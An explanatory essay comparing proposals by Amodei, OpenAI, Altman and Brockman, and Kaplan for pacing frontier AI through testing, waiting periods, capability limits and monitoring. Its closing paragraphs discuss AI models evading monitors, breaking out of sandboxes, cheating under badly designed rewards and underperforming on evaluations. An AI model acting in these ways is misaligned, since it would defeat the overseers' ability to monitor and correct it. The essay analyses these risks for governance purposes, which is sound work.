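In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models like aeroplanes. A government agency or licensed private body would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release. An Anthropic page with the same title limits the proposed rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

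The plan does not make interpretability a condition. That is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because experts can learn a good deal about a model's abilities by trying hard to draw them out. Loss of control also depends on the model's aims, so testers would need either evidence from the model's internals or a convincing argument that the model is unable to cause it.

Such a plan needs an evaluator with the power to block releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, a US government body, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Developers may also go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would approve models by default.

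Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further, because they also cover what companies do with models before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with a government power to block, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". It also lists a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before continuing. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people can't control.

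Embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access, could be most useful for internal evidence. They could run probes on a model, read its training records and see which results the company left out. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies that have promised such access are not fully providing it, partly to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also asks who would audit the risk assessments, since a company could probably game them if it wanted to.

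The waiting period would give researchers time to examine a model, though it doesn't specify what they must find. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. The company has also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The last of Amodei's rules would let the authorities block training or use if a model's abilities passed a limit before its safeguards were adequate. How much anyone would need to know about the model's internals depends on which safeguards count as adequate.

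OpenAI's proposal comes closest to making understanding a condition. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring models by how well they predict text before later training teaches them to reason and follow instructions. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to tools that monitor written reasoning.

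In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They think the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can monitor the model, which requires much less than full interpretability. A monitor that reliably catches dangerous plans could be enough, even if nobody could explain the rest of the network. But if models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, the monitor will probably have to read their internal activity. Altman and Brockman add that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They think society must decide how far AI should go, but they have not yet proposed a figure for the limit or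 said who would enforce it.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that a limit based on this measure has serious drawbacks. The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same score for predicting text, 0.904 and 0.902 (lower is better), but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, at 0.876, but scored only 137 on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach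 models to cheat.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of overall ability, embedded auditors, a delay before a new model helps build its successor, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan concedes that stronger models can do more reasoning without showing it, but expects that better monitors can still catch particular acts, such as breaking out of a sandbox. The evasion tests are the most useful addition because they measure the danger itself instead of general intelligence. They also don't require anyone to understand the model's circuits. But like DeepMind's stealth tests, they work only if the model tries its best. An evaluator who doubted that would need internal evidence, or another way to draw out the model's full ability, before trusting the result.
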